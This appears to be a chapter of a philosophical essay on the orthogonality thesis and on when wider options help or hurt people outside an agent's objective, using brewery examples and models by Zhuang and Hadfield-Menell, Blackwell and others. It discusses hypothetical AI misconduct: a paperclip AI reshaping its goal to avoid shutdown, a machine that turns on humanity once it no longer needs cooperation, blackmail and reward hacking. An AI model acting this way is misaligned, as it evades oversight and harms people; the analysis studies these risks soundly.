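The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. If it is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but it doesn't follow that intelligent systems will usually be unkind. Similarly, a person of any height could speak any language, but a tall person who grew up in Oslo probably speaks Norwegian.

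Suppose developers build 1,000 highly capable systems, and 990 of them have objectives that give proper weight to outsiders' interests. That would make the thesis no less true than if only 10 did. To find out which number is closer to reality, we would have to look at how developers make these systems.

Bostrom and Armstrong both recognise this. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. He also thinks we can sometimes predict an agent's goals, for instance if we know what its designers want and that they are competent. Armstrong points out that a real AI will come from a particular team aiming at a narrow range of goals. He says the thesis is mainly useful to designers as a warning that high intelligence isn't enough.

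The same distinction applies to the evidence about scientists. Armstrong observes that their ethics have varied widely, from Darwin's humanitarianism to the crimes of Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber. Aaronson observed that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. They can both be right, because Armstrong's examples show that high intelligence can coexist with bad ethics, while Aaronson's claim is about how often it does.

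Hall makes a similar claim about frequency when he cites a strong negative correlation between criminality and IQ. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that the correlation may be due to how human brains and societies work, which machines needn't share. They also suggest that people expect intelligent beings to have other good qualities partly because they like intelligence. These are good reasons not to apply the human correlation to machines without further evidence, but they aren't evidence that machines will lack it.

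The conclusion that capable AI systems will usually harm outsiders needs more premises. One is that developers will usually fail to include outsiders' interests in the objective, either because they don't try or because it is too difficult. Bostrom argues that simple goals, such as calculating pi, would probably be easier to build into a machine than human values. Muehlhauser and Helm add that every moral theory philosophers have proposed seems to have consequences that people find repugnant, so a designer has no agreed theory to program in. These arguments apply less directly to a machine that learns from human writing or from people's judgements of its behaviour, as most leading systems now do, than to one whose goals someone has to write out in full. A system that learns this way has far more information about human values than a formula would provide, though it could learn what people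 value without valuing it too.

Another premise is that an agent that ignores outsiders will often have reason to harm them. Bostrom argues that even a machine whose only goal is to count sand often wouldn't leave people alone, because many different final goals give an agent the same reasons to stay in existence and acquire resources (the instrumental convergence thesis). Even an agent whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep using resources to check that it had made them properly, if nothing else seemed more useful. But he accepts that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or whose rivals are equally powerful.

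The conclusion also needs a premise about power. An agent may want something harmful but be unable to get it, because it depends on people who can refuse it or switch it off. Bostrom illustrates how this could change with a machine that cooperates with people because that is the best way to calculate more decimals of pi. If it later expected to calculate more by destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once. Kant's shopkeeper would be in a similar position if he no longer needed his customers' trust.

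The optimistic conclusion that the intelligent systems we build will usually be kind needs separate support. Developers would have to want the objective to include outsiders' interests, succeed in including them, and keep them there as the system became more capable. Even then, it might not be enough for most systems to be kind. If 10 systems in 1,000 ignored outsiders, the danger would depend on how much harm one of them could do before anyone stopped it.

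Danaher has some sympathy for the idea that moral beliefs can motivate, but he recommends acting for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because the question is unsettled and a mistake could be disastrous. Someone could follow that advice and still expect most capable systems to turn out well.

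## The view that a mind able to invent means will also revise its ends

A baker wants to sell the cheapest loaf in town. She finds cheaper flour, then a quicker way to prove the dough, and finally a recipe that hardly counts as bread. She may then wonder why she wanted to sell the cheapest loaf.

Critics of the neutral view expect a capable enough mind to question its aims in this way and change them. Some of their arguments for this are much better than others.

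### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine a common argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The first premise is that superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human ability in virtually every field, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because "intelligence" means something different in each. They think an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, whereas the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence.

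Müller and Cannon ask what an AI would have to do to become dangerous. A chess program that considers only the board threatens nobody, however well it plays. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that thinks about its electricity supply and its opponents' psychology, and may conclude that the safest way to win is to kill everyone. To reach that conclusion, it has to consider the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can do this, and can think of bribing its opponent, would be unable to ask whether winning at chess matters or whether other things matter more.

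They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may even decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. This example is not enough to support their case, because the general gives up one goal to serve a higher one, which the neutral view also expects. To support their case, the general would have to ask whether the war was worth winning, and someone could be very good at running wars without ever asking that.

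Häggström agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would, but he doubts that it would often change that goal. The agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and until it changes its goal, its only standard is its current goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might consider preserving ecosystems instead, but it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would usually keep the one it has.

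He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A very intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely than a stupid one to believe it. Similarly, a machine that cares only about winning at Go can consider whether it is better to keep promises. If the machine takes "better" to mean "leads to more wins", it will correctly answer that keeping promises is no better when doing so doesn't change the number of wins.

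The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip-making machine couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more and change its goal. Häggström answered that the goal of a machine that did this had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But if any goal an agent abandons after reflection was never its final goal, then by definition no agent can revise a final goal through reflection. The machine's builders would still need to know whether it will keep making paperclips after thinking it over, and the definition doesn't help them predict that. Häggström admits that his answer is a little circular, since it assumes that agents can have stable final goals.

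An AI can sometimes serve its current goal by changing it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a paperclip-making AI whose programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe from being switched off. So it rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and lets them see that it has done so.

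Suppose the AI would make 1 million paperclips if nobody stopped it, but has a 90% chance of being switched off if it cares only about paperclips, so it can expect to make 100,000. If it divided its efforts between paperclips and what the programmers want, it would make only 500,000, but the chance of a shutdown might fall to 10%. It could then expect to make 450,000, so changing its goal would serve the old goal better.

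In this case, foresight does lead an agent to adopt other people's interests as its own. But this happens only if the agent cares how others will treat it and they can see at least part of its goal. Miller and colleagues say that an AI far more powerful than anyone around it would have no such reason to change its goal. In the example, an AI that nobody could switch off would expect 1 million paperclips from keeping its goal and 500,000 from sharing its efforts.

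Even if Müller and Cannon are right, their argument doesn't show that capable machines will be safe. They accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Deciding what a vague goal means

People often lack the kind of definite goal that Häggström's paperclip-maker has. A couple who want a good retirement can compare pensions, but they also have to decide what a good retirement would be, which might be travelling, keeping a garden or living near their grandchildren. Those activities would make up the good retirement, whereas a pension is a means to it.

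Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds this distinction in Aristotle, who wrote of choosing what is "toward the end". Wiggins says the phrase can refer to a means to a settled end, such as a cloak for someone who is cold or a drug for someone in pain. It can also refer to a constituent of the end, something that counts in itself as achieving all or part of it. On his reading, Aristotle thought that discovering and specifying the end was partly an intellectual problem and belonged to practical wisdom.

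Solving that problem can take as much invention as finding means. The couple may have thought only of travel and gardening until one of them suggests taking in foreign students. They may then realise that they would most like to spend their time this way, although neither had wanted to before.

Have they changed their goal or only specified it? One way to tell is to look at how they rank their options. A vague goal ranks some options and leaves others unranked. Theirs puts a comfortable retirement above a miserable one, but doesn't say whether a garden is better than travel. Let *x* ≻ *y* mean that the old goal ranks *x* above *y*, and let *x* ≻′ *y* mean that the new one does. The couple have only specified their goal if

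*x* ≻ *y* implies *x* ≻′ *y*, for every pair of options

Someone who fills gaps in their ranking of options without reversing any of it keeps the same goal. For example, a person planning their retirement could decide to take in students without changing their goal, if that was among the options they hadn't ranked. If they gave away their savings and chose the miserable retirement they had always wanted to avoid, they would have changed the goal.

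A good reply for the neutral view is that much of what looks like revising an end is only making it more specific, which doesn't change what the end had already settled. For example, a man who wants revenge can be very creative about what would count as revenge without becoming any less vengeful.

The test is hard to apply because people often can't say what a vague goal already included. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value warm cheer over money. We could say that Scrooge changed his final goal, or that he had always wanted happiness and learned a better way to get it. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between the two descriptions.

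Something also has to guide the choice between specifications. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a dissertation that draws on Aristotle and Kant, points out that how best to specify one end depends partly on the agent's other ends, which may conflict. The employee who sabotaged his rival may have started out wanting success at work, which he could have specified as doing the job well or as outranking his colleague. Concern for fairness would have counted against sabotage, but without it, careful thought about what success meant might have led him to the same plan.

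Wiggins's reading of Aristotle is also open to dispute. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, worries that it leaves the virtues with no common measure, so that only a person's feel for the situation can settle conflicts between them. He proposes a reading that avoids this problem. If Wiggins is right, the outcome of deliberation depends heavily on what sort of person is deliberating.

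### Petersen's argument from coherence

Petersen uses the same idea to argue that a superintelligence might become ethical without anyone programming it to be. He starts by pointing out that an instruction to maximise paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or clips that are 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use, or any clips at all if there is no paper left to hold together. Nobody could program in all the answers, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

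A machine seems unable to learn a final goal, because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason was its real goal all along, which is the answer Häggström gave Lindenfors. If it changes its goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

Petersen's way out is coherence. The machine looks for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. He says this standard has enough content to guide reasoning, but is too formal to be a goal itself. He then argues that it would draw in other people:

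1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future self.
2. Software can copy and redesign itself, so for a machine there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor with the same goal.
3. The machine is itself a successor of the people who designed it, so it should also take account of what they were aiming at. They presumably wanted paperclips that someone could use.
4. Its designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so it ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

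For the first step, Petersen borrows the character Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Like Parfit's man, Hortense doesn't care about pain she will feel on a future Tuesday, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that she hardly counts as one agent.

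The third step looks weakest. An agent has a reason to care about its successors because they will carry out its plans, which its predecessors can't do. A woman who inherits an orchard may know exactly what her father wanted for it and still sell the land for housing. Petersen could answer that a machine with an unfinished goal has no better guide than its designers' wishes. That seems reasonable for questions the goal leaves open, such as whether staples count, but less convincing where the machine already has a firm preference and those wishes would only hinder it.

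Petersen acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover a machine with a goal simple enough to program in full, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described object. He also acknowledges that the argument needs several claims to be true together, and he gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. Six independent claims, each 82% likely, would have about the same chance of all being true.

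He also does not think that coherence alone is enough. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. We would need a standard for goals other than coherence to say that this Caligula has made a mistake.

### Moral truths that move whoever sees them

Moral realists believe that there is such a standard, because some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, argues that if they are right, an extremely intelligent AI would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would give up paperclips because it was rational. This is a version of the objection to Bostrom that Danaher set out. It needs two premises, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and that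 anyone who sees a moral truth is moved to act on it (moral internalism). If only the first is true, the landowner could discover that evicting his tenants is wrong and evict them anyway. If only the second is true, an AI could be moved by a false moral belief, and a sincere belief that it had a duty to make paperclips would make it more dangerous.

Häggström counts three conditions, because there could be moral truths that no amount of intelligence would reveal. He calls the three together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that they all hold, but accepts that if they do, most of his argument about paperclip-makers keeping their goals fails.

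Bentham's Bulldog argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics, and that if it can find mathematical truths it can find moral ones. But if the AI gets its mathematics wrong, its bridges will fall down, while its false moral views may never cause a prediction to fail and may be perfectly consistent with one another. It could therefore become far better at mathematics without anything pushing it towards better ethics.

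Kant disagrees about the second premise with the philosopher Bernard Williams, whose view was closer to Hume's. Williams thought reason can move someone only by connecting with a motive they already have, such as a desire (*Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998).

Williams allowed that imagination can lead people to new motives. The landowner might picture his tenants' first night without a home and find, to his surprise, that he minds. This is probably the best case for the idea that an inventive mind will revise its ends, because the same ability that invents means also changes what the person wants. But on Williams's account, it works only if the landowner already has some disposition that the picture can affect. A torturer could picture his victim's pain just as vividly and enjoy it.

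Dung says that the argument from realism misunderstands what internalism implies. If internalism is true by definition, it affects how we describe an AI but doesn't make the AI any safer. Suppose we say that nobody believes an action is wrong unless the belief motivates them. Then an AI that isn't motivated doesn't have the belief, but it could still predict very accurately what people will call wrong and use those predictions to avoid getting caught.

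Bentham's Bulldog thinks moral realism is about 85% likely to be true, but gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds.

### Values in evolved and trained minds

All these arguments are about whether thinking will change a goal that a mind already has. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence and values were never separate in living things, and that both evolved because they helped organisms survive and reproduce. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so the taste both predicts harm and motivates the animal not to eat. Even vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely filters out the background.

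Heylighen thinks any intelligence that works in the real world needs values to tell it what is relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to consider 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, to examine every possibility. No computer could do that, and everyday life has far more possibilities than chess. Consistent with Heylighen's view, Morris and colleagues found that people tend to think first of options they have valued before.

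Heylighen's argument is a good one against the idea of a searcher that surveys every option and only then consults its goal. But it doesn't show whose interests a mind's values will include. A bat's echolocation is full of values in his sense, since it separates prey from obstacles, but those values don't include the moth's interests. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness. If intelligence and values are inseparable in evolved minds, the values are mainly ones that served the organism and its offspring.

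He doesn't think that large language models have values of this kind, because they don't have to keep themselves alive and their goals come from users. He calls what they have "acquired preferences". But he argues that the orthogonality thesis fails for them too, because they learn their knowledge and their preferences together from human writing. A model will very probably complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" by calling it wrong, because people usually do. He puts the probability that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest using human flesh at zero.

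His argument does carry over to trained systems in part, because a model's habits of completing text will often reflect the values of the people who wrote what it learned from. But human writing also includes war memoirs, crime novels and court records, so the same training teaches a model how cruel and dishonest people think. Which of these it draws on will depend on the request and on later training. (Training that alters a model's goals comes up in "What AI systems do when they can find more options".)

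Heylighen's own examples also count against his confidence. He says a model trying to save a user from dismissal might look for incriminating evidence about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He expects developers to prevent this by training the model to refuse requests or steps that break ethical norms. He may be right, but if a model acquired its values along with its knowledge, it shouldn't need separate training to rule out something as obviously wrong as blackmail. He also warns that forcing a model to maximise a single measure would encourage reward hacking, which suggests that developers can separate a system's abilities from its values, even if doing so would be unwise.

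### What revised ends would mean for outsiders

If Müller and Cannon are right that very capable agents can question their goals, we would still need to know what goals they would adopt instead. An agent that gave up collecting stamps to conquer its neighbours would have revised its ends too. Müller and Cannon don't assume that the new goals would suit us. They say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might accept those arguments.

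On Wiggins's account of deliberation, an agent working out what a vague goal involves would include outsiders only if something else it cares about gave it a reason to. Petersen's argument would give outsiders a much larger place, because the machine would have to take everyone's goals into account when working out its own. But those goals conflict, as he acknowledges. The factory owner who wants to expand and the neighbour who wants quiet can't both get everything they want, and a coherent settlement could still go badly for one of them.

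If the argument from realism succeeded, the result for outsiders would depend on what the moral truth was. Häggström discusses the possibility, raised by Bostrom, that only pleasure has value. A superintelligence that discovered this would have a strong moral reason to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for humans and converting nearly all the rest of the universe. Even a perfectly moral agent might therefore choose something the people affected would refuse, so its third options wouldn't always be benign in the sense used here.

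A system that absorbed its values from human writing would probably treat outsiders about as well as the writers did. That is fairly good for strangers in need of help, but less good for the factory-farmed chickens in McCluskey's example.

Revision could also harm people whose interests an agent already takes into account. Miller and colleagues imagine a world of many equally matched AI systems in which any that falls slightly behind its rivals is unlikely to survive. Each would replace almost all of its original goal with one that helped it bargain and compete. Their example is a paperclip-maker, but an AI that started out caring about people would be under the same pressure to stop caring about them.

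## When a larger set of options helps people outside the objective

A brewery manager knows two ways to get rid of warm waste water. He can pipe it into the stream, which is cheap but ruins the fishing for people downstream, or he can pay a contractor to take it away. Later he thinks of selling it to a greenhouse that needs the heat. Later still, he thinks of charging other firms to take their waste too, and dumping all of it at night down a disused shaft that leads to the village well.

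Both new ideas are good for the brewery, but only the greenhouse is good for the neighbours.

### Four options and a weight

Let *S* be an option's monthly value to the brewery and *V* its value to the neighbours as a group, both in thousands of pounds. If *V* is zero, the option makes no difference to them.

| Option | *S* | *V* |
|---|---|---|
| A: pipe it into the stream | 5 | −4 |
| B: pay a contractor | 2 | 0 |
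| C: sell it to the greenhouse | 6 | 1 |
| D: take in other waste and use the shaft | 9 | −10 |

The manager chooses the option with the highest score *U*, where

*U* = *S* + *wV*

Here *w* is the weight he gives to the neighbours' interests, and *V* corresponds to *w*(*x*) in the earlier comparison of option sets. If *w* is 0, the neighbours are outsiders, and if it is 1, he values a pound of theirs the same as a pound of the brewery's.

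With *w* = 0 he starts with A, moves to C when he thinks of it, and then moves to D. As with the delivery firm, new options can't lower his score, which rises from 5 to 6 to 9. But the neighbours' score goes from −4 to 1 to −10.

With *w* = 0.5 the scores are 3 for A, 2 for B, 6.5 for C and 4 for D, so he moves from A to C and stays there. With *w* = 0.2 they are 4.2, 2, 6.2 and 7, so D still wins. He is indifferent between C and D when

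6 + *w* = 9 − 10*w*

which gives *w* = 3/11, or about 0.27. Below that weight he uses the shaft.

Another kind of manager gives the neighbours no weight but obeys a rule against any option with *V* below 0. Yet another accepts any option with *S* of at least 5, so he stops looking once he has thought of the stream.

| Manager | Knows A and B | Also thinks of C | Also thinks of D |
|---|---|---|---|
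| *w* = 0 | A (neighbours −4) | C (+1) | D (−10) |
| *w* = 0.2 | A (−4) | C (+1) | D (−10) |
| *w* = 0.5 | A (−4) | C (+1) | C (+1) |
| *w* = 0, with a rule that *V* must be at least 0 | B (0) | C (+1) | C (+1) |
| Content with *S* = 5 | A (−4) | Never looks | Never looks |

The contented manager never finds the greenhouse, which would have been better for everyone, but he never finds the shaft either. So low ambition can hurt the neighbours or protect them, depending on what he would have found next. (The hospital manager with the weekend rotas also stopped looking when it suited him.)

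The rule does best for the neighbours here, even though the manager who follows it doesn't care about them. But someone has to write the rule and measure *V*, and a manager who is good at finding options may also be good at finding loopholes. *V* is also a total, so an option worth 6 to most of the village and −5 to one family would pass even though it harms that family.

### How much a new option can cost other people

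Suppose the agent moves from an old choice worth *S*₀ to itself and *V*₀ to others to a new one worth *S*₁ and *V*₁. It does so only if the new option scores at least as well:

*S*₁ + *wV*₁ ≥ *S*₀ + *wV*₀

If *w* is above 0, we can rearrange this to get

*V*₀ − *V*₁ ≤ (*S*₁ − *S*₀) / *w*

The loss to other people is therefore at most the agent's own gain divided by the weight it gives them. Moving from C to D earns the brewery 3 more, while the neighbours lose 11 because of the shaft. At a weight of 0.2, the manager would accept a loss to the neighbours of up to 15, so he chooses the shaft. At 0.5 he would accept at most 6, so he rejects it.

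If the agent gives other people's losses a weight of 1, others can't lose more than the agent gains. As the weight approaches 0, this limit grows without bound. The same limit applies to a series of new options if we compare the last choice with the first. It restricts how much others can lose for each pound the agent gains, but not the agent's total gain, so an agent with a weight of 0.5 that found a way to make £1 million could still cost other people £2 million.

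The neighbours might want a stronger assurance, that no new idea will ever leave them worse off. If ties leave the agent's choice unchanged, they have this assurance exactly when the agent never strictly prefers an option that is worse for them. The proof has two short parts:

- Suppose the agent never has such a preference. It changes its choice only when it strictly prefers the new option, so the new option can't be worse for the neighbours.
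- Suppose it does strictly prefer some option *y* to another option *x*, although *y* is worse for them. If it knows only *x* and then thinks of *y*, it will switch, and they will lose.

This is much harder to satisfy than it appears from the table. The manager with a weight of 0.5 looked safe only because of the order in which he thought of the options. If he had known only about the contractor and then thought of the stream, he would have switched (3 beats 2) and left the neighbours 4 worse off. For these four options, he needs a weight of at least 3/4 to be safe in every order, because A earns the brewery 3 more than B and leaves the neighbours 4 worse off.

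If options can have any values of *S* and *V*, no fixed weight *w* is enough, because there is always a possible option that earns the agent more than *w* pounds for each pound it costs other people. The assurance that a larger set of options won't leave them worse off then holds only if the agent puts their interests first and uses its own only to break ties, or if whatever is better for the agent is never worse for them.

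Even under the rule that *V* must be at least 0, finding a new option can leave the neighbours worse off. If the manager found an option worth 7 to the brewery and 0 to the neighbours, he would choose it over the greenhouse, and they would lose 1. The rule only guarantees that they won't end up below 0.

The neutral view, that other people can count on an agent's search only if their interests are among the things it wants, needs two corrections. First, people whose interests the agent ignores can still gain by luck, as the neighbours did when the manager found the greenhouse. If he had thought of the shaft first, the greenhouse would have made no difference. Second, people can sometimes count on an interest they share with the agent. If the brewery drew its own water from the village well, the shaft might be worth only 3 to it instead of 9, and the manager would keep selling to the greenhouse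 without caring about anyone else.

However, including people in the objective may not help them. The manager who gives his neighbours a weight of 0.2 makes the same three choices as the manager who doesn't care about them at all.

### What happens on average

Neither derivation tells us how often new options hurt other people. For that we need to know how *S* and *V* vary together. Suppose the agent draws *n* options at random from a large pool in which *S* and *V* follow bell curves (formally, a joint normal distribution), each with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of *ρ* between them. The average *V* of the option it chooses will then differ from the average *V* of the pool by

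*e*(*n*) × (*ρ* + *w*) / √(1 + 2*ρw* + *w*²)

where *e*(*n*) is the average of the highest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100.

So on average, more options help other people if *w* is greater than −*ρ*, and hurt them if it is smaller. If what suits the agent tends to suit them (*ρ* = 0.3), an agent that ignores their interests leaves them 0.46 better off than the pool average when it has 10 options, and 0.75 better off when it has 100. If their interests tend to conflict with the agent's (*ρ* = −0.5), it leaves them 0.77 worse off with 10 options and 1.25 worse off with 100. Giving their interests a weight of 0.2 reduces these losses to about 0.50 and 0.82, but the losses still grow as the agent finds more options.

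People who expect wider foresight to make agents kinder tend to think of cases such as trade and the window in the library, where options that are better for the agent also tend to be better for others. Pessimists tend to think of cases where the agent and everyone else need the same land, money or attention.

### Why omitted interests tend to lose when resources are shared

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse the pessimists' kind of case. A designer cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system an objective that mentions only some of them. Their model makes these assumptions:

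- The designer always prefers more of every attribute.
- Every attribute uses up some of a shared limit, so raising one at the limit means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- The system's objective rises with each attribute it mentions and ignores the others.
- The system keeps improving its score until it gets as close as possible to the highest attainable.

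Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the state wouldn't be final, because the system could still improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the resources this freed to raise an attribute in its objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the minimum might be tolerable. But their second theorem gives a condition under which, for any level of utility, full optimisation will take the designer below that level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of the kind described if and only if, for every level of utility, the possible states that give the designer at least that much form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing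 returns help to produce this condition, because each further gain in one attribute becomes worth less than the losses it requires in the others.

One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, since well-being in particular is very hard to measure. When a simulation optimizes this objective, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

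For example, suppose no attribute can go below 0 and the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. But the system's objective counts only revenue and engagement, so it continues until those are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0, for a total of 14.1. Designers who judged the system by its early results would have been pleased with it.

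If the objective gave diversity and well-being a tenth of the weight of the other two, each would end at about 0.7, which is better than 0 but far below 5.

The omitted interests in this model belong to the designer, but the proof of the first theorem doesn't depend on this. It also applies to an outsider's interests if they draw on the same limited resource.

The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something useful. An orchard owner may not care about his neighbour's bees, but he gains nothing by harming them, because they pollinate his trees. More generally, an interest that helps the agent reach its goal doesn't compete with that goal in the way the model requires. The theorems also describe where optimisation ends up, and a real agent may stop well before that. So they are good evidence that an ignored interest is at risk when it competes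 for the same resources, but they don't show how many interests do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the system keeps every omitted attribute exactly where it was. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, provided its objective matches what the designer wants from the remaining attributes. The brewery rule is similar, but it only keeps the neighbours' position above zero instead of fixing it. Keeping every omitted attribute fixed is hard in practice because the list is long and partly unknown.

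The other remedy is to change the objective as circumstances change. This guarantees nothing without further assumptions, since the system might do enormous damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone could respond. In that worst case, the designer does best to switch it off immediately. If we assume that the system never wastes resources, people can keep improving their position by listing the attributes they currently care about most in the objective and revising the list regularly. For this to work, the system must also change the world slowly enough for people to keep up and not interfere with the revisions.

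### Better information for one agent and for several

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what each option would lead to. Foresight improves an agent's knowledge of outcomes, and a famous theorem states when that improvement is worth having.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) defines an experiment as any observation that depends on the true state of the world, which is one of a fixed, finite list of possible states. He calls one experiment more informative than another if, for every set of available actions and every way of assigning losses to them, a person who observes the first can achieve any pattern of average losses that is possible with the second.

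Blackwell proved that this holds whenever we can reproduce the second experiment by adding random noise to the first, so we can establish it without checking every decision anyone might face. He proved the converse only for cases with two possible states. Two years later, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that the two comparisons are equivalent and removed an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

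Suppose a village has an even chance of flooding. If a volunteer comes with sandbags, he does 1 unit of good if it floods and wastes 1 unit of effort if it doesn't. If he stays home, he gets 0. Without a forecast, he can expect 0. With a forecast that is right 70% of the time, he can expect 0.2, and with one that is right 90% of the time, he can expect 0.4. We could turn the better forecast into the worse one by randomly reversing one in four of its predictions, so Blackwell's theorem applies.

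A burglar who robs empty houses during floods might have the same numbers as the volunteer. He would gain just as much from the better forecast, because the theorem holds for any objective. Of the two, the villagers would want only the volunteer to have it.

Better information also gives a decision-maker a larger set of options. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (Perez-Richet, 2017) shows that her information improves in Blackwell's sense exactly when she can achieve a larger set of combinations of actions and states. For example, only someone with a perfect forecast can carry out the plan "go out if it floods and stay in if it doesn't." The limit derived earlier therefore applies on average to better information too, so other people's average loss from it is at most the agent's average gain divided by *w*.

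The theorem applies to a single decision-maker who gets the information free and to whom nobody else reacts. Suppose one of two farms is certain to flood, at a cost of £10,000, and neither farmer knows which. Both would gladly agree now to share the cost. If an accurate forecast arrives first, the farmer whose land is safe will refuse. Beforehand, both might have preferred no forecast.

Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, note that such cases can't arise in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, more information never lowers the equilibrium payoff of the player who receives it, so the opponent's payoff can only stay the same or fall. (In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone.)

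There is some dispute about whether information harms the person who gets it in other games. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that the usual examples compare equilibria of two different games, one with the information and one without. If we treat both as parts of one larger game, a player can't end up worse off when only that player's information improves. Lehrer and Rosenberg explain that a player may prefer not to receive information because the others would know he was receiving it. Neyman's argument supports the value of information to the person who has it, but doesn't show that anyone else benefits.

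*Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) comes closest to a guarantee for everyone. It considers games in which, with finer information, one set of payoffs is best for every player. It proves that the players can reach those payoffs in equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player more. The condition is strong, since the players must agree on which outcome is best. Even then, they might settle on a worse equilibrium if they failed to coordinate.

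They also prove that the guarantee needs this condition. For any range of possible payoffs (formally, a convex polyhedron) in which no single outcome is best for everyone, there is some game with that range in which a player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. The range of payoffs alone therefore can't rule out harm from more information, though information need not do harm in every such game. The result for option sets was similar, since other people were safe from every new option only if the agent never preferred something worse for them.

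### How much choice to leave the agent

The neighbours can't change what the manager wants, but a regulator might restrict what he can do. Economists call this the delegation problem. A principal lets an agent choose because the agent knows more, but the agent has different preferences and may act on them.

Most of this work starts from Bengt Holmström's 1984 model. In it, the principal can't pay the agent according to results and can only limit the agent's decision, which is a single number such as the size of a budget. Only the agent knows the state of the world. Holmström mostly assumed that the principal permits one unbroken range of numbers. Under this assumption and some further technical conditions, he found that the principal should give more freedom to an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's. Later economists called this the ally principle. It can fail when the best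 set of permitted decisions has gaps, and a closer ally may then deserve less freedom.

In Holmström's model every decision within the limits is always possible, so the agent never finds a new option. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study a problem closer to the brewery's. The principal doesn't know which projects are available to the agent. He can check the project the agent proposes, but can't see the alternatives the agent passed over.

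Each project is worth *u* to the agent and *v* + *αu* to the principal, where *α* is the weight the principal gives the agent's interests. The projects are independent draws from the same distribution. The principal can't pay for good choices and must commit to his rules in advance.

Armstrong and Vickers began by asking which mergers a competition authority should permit if it wants to maximise total welfare, meaning profits plus the benefit to consumers. Permitting every merger that raises total welfare may not achieve this, because a firm with several possible mergers will propose the most profitable one that the authority permits, which may not be the one that raises total welfare the most.

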